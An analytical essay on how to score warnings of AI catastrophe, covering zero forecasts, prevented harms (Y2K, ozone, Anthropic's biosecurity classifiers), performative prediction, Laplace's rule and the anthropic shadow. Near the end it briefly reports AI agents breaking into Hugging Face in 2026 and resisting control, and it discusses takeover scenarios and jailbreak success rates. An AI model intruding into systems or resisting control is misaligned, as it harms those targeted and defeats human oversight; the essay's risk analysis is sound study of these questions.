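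A discussion of *It's 2030 and we fucked up* on the forum LessWrong shows the difficulty of judging conditional warnings. One participant thought the book's story, in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity, was less likely than it once seemed, and said there should be warning signs if the world were heading that way. Another thought *AI 2027* described roughly what would happen, but that nobody could rule out Sable. The first participant asked which warning signs *AI 2027* would lead them to expect, which is the question to ask anyone who makes a conditional warning.

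A warner who thinks there is a 60% chance that dangerous AI will misbehave in tests must also think there is a 40% chance that it will behave well. If a sceptic puts the chance of misbehaviour at only 10%, misbehaviour favours the warner by 6 to 1 and good behaviour favours the sceptic by 2.25 to 1. A warner who counts misbehaviour as proof and good behaviour as a disguise is treating both outcomes as support for the warning. A sufficiently clever AI might behave perfectly until the day it took over, but if that is the whole claim, nothing people observe beforehand can count for or against it, and the only reasons to believe it are arguments about AI itself.

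### Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%

Narayanan, who posts about AI on X to nearly 60,000 followers, debated Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast in November 2026. Asked for his probability of doom, he first said probably 0%, and maybe 5% at the high end. He later settled on "literally zero" by 2050 and said that the death of all humans was completely ruled out. Yet he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and gives a 5% chance that every human will have swapped their body for silicon by 2050.

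No evidence can move a forecast of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who starts at one in 100,000 would rise to about 1% after seeing evidence a thousand times more probable if doom is coming than if it isn't, and to 91% after a second, independent piece of equal strength. Narayanan would stay at zero after both. When Shapira asked him to imagine an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack, he answered that he already expected much crazier things than that.

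His reasons don't support such an extreme number. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future because many AIs will compete, that someone has to pay for every data centre, and that the physical world changes slowly. These are reasonable arguments for a low probability. But if there is a 1% chance that they are mistaken, and a 1% chance of doom if they are, the probability of doom is at least one in 10,000. He also appeals to other people's opinions, saying that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050 and that all economists agree with him. But Shapira had earlier debated the economist Noah Smith, who put the probability at 0.1%.

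Answering 0% instead of 0.1% improves Narayanan's score only slightly if he is right. If humanity reaches 2050, he will have given that outcome a probability 1.001 times as high as Smith, who put the risk at 0.1%. If it doesn't, his logarithmic score will be infinitely bad. Many people who say "0%" only mean "too small to worry about", so whoever scores the forecasts should ask them for the largest number they would accept. Narayanan's first answer suggests that his might be 5%, which is half of Hubinger's minimum, although Hubinger's covers only the next ten years.

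A forecast of exactly 100% has the same defect. Someone who took the book's title literally could learn nothing from progress in alignment research, however good, and would change their mind only if someone built superhuman AI and people survived. Someone who said 95% could be persuaded earlier. A result ten times as likely if the title is false as if it is true would lower their estimate to 66%, and a second such result would lower it to 16%.

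## Allowing for harms that were prevented

Someone who warned that a disaster had an 80% chance of happening should lose a good deal of credibility if it doesn't happen, unless people heeded the warning and prevented it. In that case, the forecast is recorded as a miss even though the warning was useful. Anyone whose forecast failed can use this excuse, known as the prevention effect, so a judge has to check it like any other claim.

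### Forecasts that change what happens

The better-known case is the opposite one, in which a warning causes the harm it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails in 1932 because a false rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. He remarked that the prophet will then cite the failure as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. The prophet's critics can then cite the outcome as proof that the warning was wrong, which is also misleading.

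In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that nobody could forecast the economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

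Suppose a harm has an 80% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and every ten points in the published forecast prompt enough precautions to cut that chance by six points. A warner who publishes 80% brings the chance down to 32%, and so seems to have exaggerated. A warner who publishes 50% brings it down to 50%. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards the second warner, whose expected score is better (0.25 against 0.45), even though the first warning reduces the risk more. Warners can avoid this problem by publishing a conditional forecast, "80% if nobody acts", alongside their forecast of what will actually happen.

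Machine-learning researchers faced the same difficulty when people began using their models to make decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper argues that developers should judge a model by the outcomes that follow from using it, not by how well it fits older data.

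Hospitals offer clear examples of heeded warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Models that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore look the least accurate. The most reliable check is to randomly assign some hospital units to use the model and others to work without it, then compare their patients. Without such a trial, it helps to know how often doctors acted on the alerts. If they usually did, poor measured accuracy may be a sign that the warnings worked.

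### How much a quiet outcome counts

Suppose a true warning means an 80% chance of harm if nobody acts, and a false alarm means no chance of harm. People act, and no harm occurs. How much this counts against the warning depends on how likely the response was to prevent the harm.

| Chance that the response would stop the harm | Chance of a quiet outcome if the warning was true | Ratio favouring "false alarm" | Belief in the warning afterwards, starting from 50% |
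|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5 | 17% |
| 30% | 44% | 2.3 | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 | 38% |
| 70% | 76% | 1.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.1 | 48% |

If h is the chance of harm when nobody acts and r is the chance that the response would stop it, the ratio is 1/(1 − h(1 − r)). If h is 80% and a judge thinks it equally likely that the response was useless or had a 70% chance of working, the chance of a quiet outcome is 20% in the first case and 76% in the second. The judge should average these to get 48%, which gives a ratio of about 2.

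The ratio never falls below 1, however good the response, so "we acted and nothing happened" can reduce the penalty for a failed forecast but can't earn the warner credit. Credit requires other evidence, and the best usually comes from a place that got the same warning and did nothing. If no harm occurs there either, the ratio favouring "false alarm" rises from 1.3 to 6.6 (1 ÷ (0.76 × 0.20)), assuming the two places are independent. If the harm does occur there, and people who called the warning a false alarm had given that a 5% chance, the two outcomes together favour the warning by about 12 to 1.

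The prevention effect also benefits sceptics, because a forecast that there was nothing to worry about is scored as correct when other people's precautions work. Reassurance can also turn out wrong because it persuaded people to drop the precautions that were keeping them safe.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that this problem, known as Y2K, would make banks, power grids and telephone networks fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments rewrote or replaced their software. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion. John Koskinen, who coordinated the work for the White House, put the world's total at about $200 billion in an interview in the National Communications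 System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), and other estimates were two or three times as high. On the day, there were hundreds of glitches but no serious disruption.

Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no noticeable trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

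The Senate committee had forecast otherwise. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. It was worried because those countries hadn't prepared well, so it couldn't easily credit preparation afterwards. Its final report called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising".

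Defenders of the spending have several explanations. The committee thought it had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999, and how well their contingency plans would work. It also noted that 32 countries, including Germany, had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported some. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent their patches all over the world, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. Koskinen added that those who started late knew what they could ignore, such as lifts, which engineers had spent about a year testing before they concluded that lifts were safe.

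Quiggin replied that Italy was full of computers, and that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. He also thought that if free-riding worked so well, Australia should have tried it. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because somebody had to test the lifts first, but it does suggest that far fewer organisations needed to pay for such thorough checks.

Splitting the warning into parts makes the argument easier to settle. Many of the worst scenarios depended on "embedded" chips, the ones inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001%. This part of the warning was wrong, and nobody prevented anything. The case for prevention is much stronger for the large financial systems, where programmers found and corrected date errors in millions of lines of code,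 though it is still unclear how bad the failures would have been. More than 70% of companies in surveys said they had Y2K glitches before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as evidence that most organisations could have waited and fixed things as they broke.

Some people also predicted that civilisation would collapse because programmers could never finish in time. They can't defend that forecast by saying the harm was prevented, because they predicted that the response would fail, and it either succeeded or wasn't needed.

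Experts still disagree partly because nobody did the comparison properly while the evidence was fresh. Quiggin complained in 2005 that no government had seriously evaluated the Y2K programme, and Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* made the same complaint. The officials in charge had little reason to order an evaluation. Quiggin points out that people who recommended the full programme could credit it for a quiet new year, while anyone who recommended waiting would have been blamed for every failure. People who recommend precautions against AI are often in a similar position.

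### The ozone layer

Scientists have much stronger evidence that people prevented the loss of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine in the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996.

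Damage to the ozone layer had begun before governments acted, so we know the danger was real. Researchers also observed the mechanism in 1987, when they flew instruments into the Antarctic hole and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. The amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere stopped rising in the 1990s and has since fallen slowly, as expected for gases that last for decades.

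We can't observe a world that kept using CFCs, but atmospheric scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated one in 2009. They found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065, though this result depends on how fast they assumed CFC use would grow. A better comparison arose by accident. From about 2012 somebody began making one of the banned gases again, and measurements showed that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. Researchers traced much of the gas to eastern China. When the illegal production largely stopped, the decline sped up again.

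Molina and Rowland still shouldn't get full credit for every detail. They expected gradual thinning of the ozone layer and did not foresee the Antarctic hole, so their warning was too mild for the place where the damage was worst.

### What a claim of prevention needs

A person who says that a warning prevented a harm should be able to show four things.

- An action. Somebody did something specific, and did it because of the warning. A speech or a promise to be careful is not enough, and neither is a change that people were already making for other reasons.

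- A mechanism. The action has to interfere with the process that would have caused the harm. Banning CFCs removes the source of the chlorine. Stockpiling bottled water in 1999 had no effect on software.

- Timing. The action must have taken effect before the harm was due, and the trend should bend after it, with a plausible delay. If the warner had forecast disaster for March and the new rule began in June, the rule is no excuse.

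- A comparison. Places, companies or systems that didn't act should have done worse, unless there is evidence that they were less exposed or that other people's precautions protected them too.

Without these conditions, a warner could excuse any failed forecast by claiming that the harm was prevented. A warner who meets none of them should take the full penalty, which is 5 to 1 in the table's first row. One who shows an action and a mechanism, but no comparison, has a reason to move down the table to a smaller penalty. How far down depends on how well the action works in tests.

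### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems without proper safeguards might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against that kind of misuse. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

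The action is public and dated, and the same company gave the warning and took the precaution. The mechanism is also reasonably clear. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block those that would help someone make such a weapon. When Anthropic tested an earlier version against attempts to trick a model into answering, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Those are the company's own figures, and it generated the test prompts by computer, so determined people might succeed more often. The protections were in place on the day of release, so the timing also fits.

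Anthropic can say that its filters made Claude Opus 4 harder to misuse, but it can't say that they prevented an attack. By the end of 2025, other companies had released models of roughly similar general ability that anyone could download and run without such filters, and no large biological attack using those models is publicly known either. This may be because those models are worse at biology than Claude Opus 4, or because would-be attackers are very rare.

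Amodei said only that such attacks might become possible, so a year without them hardly counts against his warning, whether or not anyone prevented them. The argument that a harm was prevented matters mainly for warnings that called the harm probable.

An experiment could provide much more evidence than another year without an incident. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and let one group use the filtered model, a second group the same model without filters, and a third group only the internet. If the group with the unfiltered model did better than the internet-only group, that would be evidence for the warning, and if it did better than the group with the filtered model, that would be evidence that the safeguard works.

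### Warnings that speed up the danger

Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but "have only accelerated it". He says their talk gave the AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. This is hard to reconcile with his view that their forecasts were wrong. If the warnings brought in a lot of money and the money sped up progress, then the warnings made forecasts of fast progress more accurate. Marcus can hold both views only if he thinks the money did little to speed up progress.

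If he is right about the effect, warners should get less credit for some of their correct predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning how the world works, and steering it towards the prediction. A warner who says that companies will race to build AGI, and whose warning starts the race, has partly steered the world towards the prediction, so the race would be poor evidence of foresight.

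This claim needs the same four things as a claim of prevention, and Marcus offers no data or comparison for it. Some testimony supports it for the early years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman acted on the ideas himself, though he may have enjoyed the irony of crediting someone who warns about AI. His testimony doesn't rule out that others would have started similar companies a year or two later.

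The evidence that warnings spurred AI investment is weaker for the boom since 2022. ChatGPT was already a huge success before the open letter of March 2023 brought the warnings to a wide public, so investors already had a good reason to spend. At least one company didn't need to believe the warnings to join the race, since Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea of AI doom.

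Better evidence would include investment memos or government papers that cite the warnings as a reason to spend more. Researchers could also show some investors and officials a warning, show others an ordinary article about AI, and ask both groups how much they would spend on AI and how strictly they would regulate it. If the warning increased support for both spending and regulation, whether the warnings made people safer would depend on which effect was larger.

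## What a safe past says about a disaster that can happen only once

People prevented some of the predicted disasters. Others never came, with or without precautions, and many sceptics think that a long run of failed predictions of catastrophe makes the next predicted catastrophe unlikely.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes this case well in Palladium. He begins after the First World War, when writers and politicians came to fear that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. In the early 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament to expect this in the next war, mainly from the air. That war killed about 7% of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, which is about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Civilisation carried on, and people went on to fear nuclear explosions, fallout covering the whole planet, nuclear winter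 (soot from burning cities blocking the sun), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

Landau-Taylor also explains the sequence. He says careful thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle, popular versions then leap to the claim that it will happen soon, and the public loses interest after waiting twenty or thirty years. If he is right that people always want such stories, an alarm about AI would have appeared whether or not AI was dangerous, so the alarm by itself is weak evidence of danger and equally weak evidence of safety.

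Zack Korman, a security engineer whose company uses AI to monitor AI agents, argued along similar lines on Shapira's podcast in October 2026. He said history is full of stories about "how it could have gone poorly and it never did". Plenty of things have gone poorly, so he presumably means that nothing has yet wiped out humanity. That is true, and we can use old mathematics to work out how much it should reassure us.

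### The rule of succession and the rule of three

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also covers disasters that have never happened. After n trials without the disaster, the chance of it on the next trial is

1/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that the disaster has the same unknown chance p on every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n quiet trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages to 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. Likewise, the average chance of n + 1 quiet trials is 1/(n + 2). If the first n trials were quiet, the chance that the next one is also quiet is the second average divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of disaster on the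 next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2).

The rule of three gives an upper limit on p, the chance of disaster in each trial, rather than a best guess. The limit is the value of p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of all passing without a disaster. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, as long as n isn't small.

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes the field seventy years old. No AI system has destroyed humanity in those seventy years, so the rule of succession gives a 1.4% chance of it happening in the next year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4%.

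Those figures cover only a single year. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next ten years are all quiet is 71/81, which leaves a 12% chance of a disaster within the decade. The upper limit allows about 35% over the same period. Hubinger's estimate, which many newspapers reported with alarm, was "more than 10%" in a decade. So a sceptic can't refute Hubinger by pointing to seventy safe years, because the standard way of turning those years into a probability gives roughly his number.

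### The choice of trial

The table applies the same mathematics to kinds of trial other than years of AI research. The last column uses the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate when n is small.

| What counts as a trial | Quiet trials so far | Chance of disaster on the next | Upper limit (5% test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of human existence | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0015% |
| A year of AI research | 70 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
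| A feared technological apocalypse | 8 | 10% | 31% |
| A year since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| A year with AI systems more capable than people | 0 | 50% | 100% |

The estimates range from one in 200,000 to one in two, though all are based on the same safe past. Anyone who quotes one has already decided which past cases resemble the future one, and that decision almost entirely determines the estimate.

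The 50% in the bottom row is the average of all the values between 0 and 1, which the rule treats as equally likely before it has any data, so it isn't evidence of danger. It also depends on the unit of time. If the trials are months instead of years, the rule gives a 50% chance of disaster in the first month and a 92% chance within the first year. For AI research, switching to months changes almost nothing (the figure for the next year is still 1.4%), because seventy years of data outweigh the starting assumption.

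Someone who knows more than Laplace assumed should start from a different estimate. A person whose background knowledge is equivalent to 998 quiet years would start at one in 1,000, and seventy more quiet years would lower her estimate only to one in 1,070. Those seventy years would matter far more to someone with no other information.

The row for feared apocalypses comes closest to Landau-Taylor's argument. The fear of new weapons between the wars and the seven later fears make eight if counted separately. A critic could object that global warming isn't over, or that three of the eight are versions of nuclear war. If we accept the count, eight false alarms in a row are good evidence that such fears don't come true 30% of the time, because the chance of that run would then be only 6%. They are poor evidence against a rate of 10%, which would make the chance 43%. To bring the estimate for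 the next fear down to 1%, a sceptic would need 98 past fears, all as serious as the fear of AI and all false.

### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 about a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule, it would have put its chance of dying on its hundredth morning at about 1%, and its estimate would have kept falling until the day it was killed.

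The chicken wrongly assumed that every morning was the same kind of trial. A farmer who raises chickens for meat kills them once they are heavy enough, so each meal brings the slaughter closer. Someone who keeps hens as pets would have fed it on the same mornings. A hundred breakfasts are nearly certain in either case, so their likelihood ratio is about 1, and they were almost no help in telling which kind of owner the chicken had. It could have learned that only by finding out something about its owner.

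Most warners have a theory of the same type, because they tie the danger to AI more capable than people. Both they and the sceptics expect the seventy years to be safe, so those years aren't evidence for either side over the other. The chicken example shows only that a pattern can break, and many long-running patterns continue. Warners still have to give reasons for thinking that AI is like the farmer.

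The danger may also have been rising gradually. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% a year in 1956 and has doubled every ten years since. The chance of getting through all seventy years without one would have been 83%. A constant danger of 0.26% a year would have given the same 83%, so the safe past fits both equally well. But the constant danger implies a 2.6% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, while the rising one implies 17% if it keeps rising at the same rate. Surviving a period can only limit our estimate of the average danger over that period.

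Landau-Taylor himself accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown, an observation from the years after the First World War that he says "remains sound". He is right that it can't tell anyone whether to fear an apocalypse in five years or five hundred. But this growth means that the trials in his sequence are not alike, and it gives a reason to expect later ones to be more dangerous. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, also considers it likely that scientific breakthroughs will make possible weapons more devastating than today's.

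### The anthropic shadow

People can look back only on failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one and survive it, and 45 lose everybody. People are still around on 55 planets, and only 5 of those have an eruption in their past, which is 9%. The true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share that survivors find in their past by a factor of

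(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

As the chance of surviving a disaster (Q) approaches zero, the factor by which the historical record understates the disaster's probability grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that nobody could have observed.

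Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nearby exploding stars. Evidence from beyond Earth is less biased, because astronomers can count stars and asteroids directly, and those counts don't depend on Earth having escaped disaster. Ćirković and colleagues listed AI among the human-made risks, but noted that the distant past generally provides little evidence about those.

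People have used this effect in the debate over AI anyway. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to a sceptic's list of failed predictions of the end of the world. It argues that people are bound to underestimate the risk because only survivors can make estimates, and adds that "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

### How long humanity has lasted

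A long record of survival can still put an upper bound on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If extinction has a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" estimates the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes by comparing how probable humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be at different levels of risk. Survival is a tenth as probable at a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year as at 1 in 100 million, and a millionth as probable at 1 in 14,000. The paper therefore concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1% per century. Counting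 from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. Suppose that humans go extinct on average after 1,000 years but usually need a million years to develop science. Nearly all human species would then die out before developing it. The few that succeeded would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short history behind them. Our scientists find a long one, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, the limits on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two. They change drastically only if science needs a fixed time, close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought that implausible because chance plays some part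 in nearly all biological and cultural change.

A sceptic cannot use these tiny numbers as the base rate for extinction by AI, because the paper can give "no similar guarantee" for risks our ancestors did not face. AI research has existed for only about 70 of those 200,000 years.

### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Thomas argues that we don't need to make any of these corrections for having survived. He imagines Jack, who lives on a planet where a supervolcano may erupt in any generation, and where each eruption may kill everybody. Thomas says that if Jack has a long record of past generations, he should conclude that the true eruption rate is close to the share of them that had eruptions, just as he would estimate a coin's chance of heads from many flips.

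Ćirković and colleagues took the true rate as known and calculated what survivors would typically see. Jack instead knows what he has seen and wants to find the rate. In an example with invented numbers, his people have lasted eleven generations with one eruption, and an eruption leaves survivors only 10% of the time. He is deciding whether eruptions happen in one generation out of two or one out of eleven.

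| Evidence | If eruptions come 1 generation in 2 | If they come 1 in 11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 280 to 1 for "1 in 11" |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for "1 in 2" |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for "1 in 11" |

The combined ratio of 72 is exactly what Jack would get from a coin that landed heads once in eleven throws, so the deaths that might have happened make no difference. The middle row alone would suggest that he should multiply his observed rate by 5.5 and expect an eruption every other generation, but the top row shows that surviving eleven generations would have been extremely unlikely if eruptions were that common.

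The remaining dispute is whether Jack may count his own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher selects ten people aged 100 who eat that diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. If he instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and they all reach 100, their survival is strong evidence about it. Defenders of the shadow think that humanity resembles the first group, because anyone who asks the question must already have survived.

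Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars and has studied Earth's history. She was never in danger, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could tell either of them anything about volcanoes. This argument seems convincing, though Thomas admits that its rule for matching beliefs to known chances will be controversial when the number of people who ever exist depends on how those chances turn out.

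A commenter under the forum post made much the same argument with a coin and a tile that usually turns red if the coin ever lands heads. People who see a blue tile have had fewer heads than average, yet they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. The post's defender replied that a person can see a tile of either colour but can't observe being dead. The commenter agreed but couldn't see why this difference should change the estimate, and nobody in the thread explained. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another post on the forum, also rejects the correction, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

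The correction can be modest even for a disaster that would certainly kill everyone. Physicists have considered whether empty space might collapse into a different state, destroying everything the collapse reached. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, instead of our survival, to limit how often this could happen. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. They concluded that collapses come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates that treating survival as ordinary evidence gives at least 4.5 billion years, less than twice their figure.

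Even if the anthropic shadow argument is right, a safe past can't be evidence of danger. If people could only ever have observed survival, observing it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and everyone should believe what they believed before. The dispute over this argument hardly matters for AI, because the safe years already have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for anyone who thinks the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet.

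### Disasters that leave survivors

The shadow applies only to events that could leave no one to record them. An AI-caused accident that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, so Q, the chance that humanity survives, and the factor are both practically 1. Even if a disaster had a 10% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the factor would be only 1.1. The absence of such disasters is therefore ordinary evidence, and warners can't dismiss it by saying that nobody would have been left to notice them.

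No AI system is publicly known to have caused a disaster with thousands of deaths in the four years or so since ChatGPT appeared. This is evidence against any warner who expected large but survivable disasters by now, but it is weaker than it may seem because the record of powerful AI is so short. If the chance of such a disaster had been as high as 50% every year, there would still have been a 6% chance of four years without one. At 10% a year, that chance would have been 66%.

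Extinction would also take much more than a large disaster. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the very different places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A long period without accidents is therefore more direct evidence against a forecast of an accident that kills millions than against a forecast of extinction.

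### Near misses

When a disaster has never happened, people often look at the occasions when it nearly did. In September 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Some people cite the decades without nuclear war as reassurance, while others cite Petrov's case, from the same history, as a warning.

The alarming and reassuring readings of a near miss can both be partly right, because the yearly risk of disaster is the chance that a dangerous incident occurs multiplied by the chance that it gets out of hand. A near miss shows that such incidents do occur, which raises our estimate of the first chance, and that somebody contained this one, which lowers our estimate of the second.

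Laplace's rule can give a rough idea of the balance. Take seventy years with at most one incident a year, and assume complete ignorance at the start about both the chance of an incident and the chance of losing control of one. With no incidents, the estimate for the next year is 1/72 for an incident and 1/2 for losing control of it, or 0.7% for a disaster. With one contained incident, the figures are 2/72 and 1/3, or 0.9%. With ten, they are 11/72 and 1/12, or 1.3%. However many contained incidents there are, the estimate stays below 1.4%, about twice the estimate with none. So under these assumptions, each near miss raises the estimated risk, but by less than the one before, because it is also evidence that incidents can be contained.

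Different background knowledge changes the result:

- If engineers know from other evidence that one incident in ten gets out of hand, each new incident raises the estimate in proportion, and ten in seventy years mean about 1.5% a year. Thirty-five contained incidents would cast doubt on the engineers' figure, since they would have had only a 2.5% chance of containing them all.

- If everybody already expected the incidents, only the containment is news, and the estimate should fall. A bank that gets a thousand fraudulent emails a day learns nothing alarming from today's thousand, but it does learn something about its filter.

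- If an incident ended harmlessly through luck, such as the right officer being on duty, it says little about how the next one will end. An incident that ran into the first of several independent safeguards is much better news than one that got past all but the last.

- If people repair the fault afterwards, the next trial is safer than the one before, and the old record overstates the danger.

Korman relies on the last of these. He expects security failures to cause damage short of extinction, and told Shapira that "then we get an opportunity to stop things". Shapira replied that he couldn't see who had the button to stop the AI companies. Korman suggested that another company could raise the alarm and the president could, if necessary, send drones. This is a better argument than pointing out that things have always turned out fine, because it gives a reason they might do so again. But it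 assumes that the failures will come in order from smallest to largest, with enough time between them to act.

Many hazards produce small disasters as well as large ones. Small asteroids hit Earth far more often than large ones, so scientists can estimate the rate of large impacts by extrapolating from small ones, though Ćirković and colleagues warn that it isn't clear where such an extrapolation should start. If a class of disasters normally comes in all sizes, a complete lack of small ones is strong evidence that large ones are rare. One commenter on the forum post used this reasoning to argue against the anthropic shadow, noting that scientists know of few, if any, natural events that nearly caused human extinction. The best candidate is the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

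Smaller events can also test whether the mechanism behind a feared disaster works. According to Palladium, the nuclear winter models relied on the assumption that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and stay there. Smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did rise but cleared much faster than the models implied. If that is right, these fires are better evidence against nuclear winter than all the years without a nuclear war, because those years never tested what the smoke would do.

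Yudkowsky's theory leaves less room for such tests, because he thinks people must align a superhuman AI on the first try. If a weaker AI can't attempt a takeover, or knows that it would fail, there may be no small takeovers to learn from, and their absence wouldn't be reassuring. But today's systems can still show whether they ignore instructions or resist control, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did in 2026. For each such incident, we again need to ask how surprising it was and how surprising its containment was.

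### What seventy quiet years rule out

How much the safe past should change someone's view of the danger depends on what they believed before. The table compares four beliefs with that of a sceptic who was sure that nothing would happen. It treats a person's survival as ordinary evidence, as Thomas recommends.

| Belief about the chance of an AI catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe since 1956 | Ratio in the sceptic's favour | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
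|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year since 1956 | 2.8% | 36 | 3% |
| 5% every year since ChatGPT, none before | 81% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.01% a year in 1956, doubling every ten years | 83% | 1.2 | 45% |
| None until AI is more capable than people | 100% | 1 | 50% |

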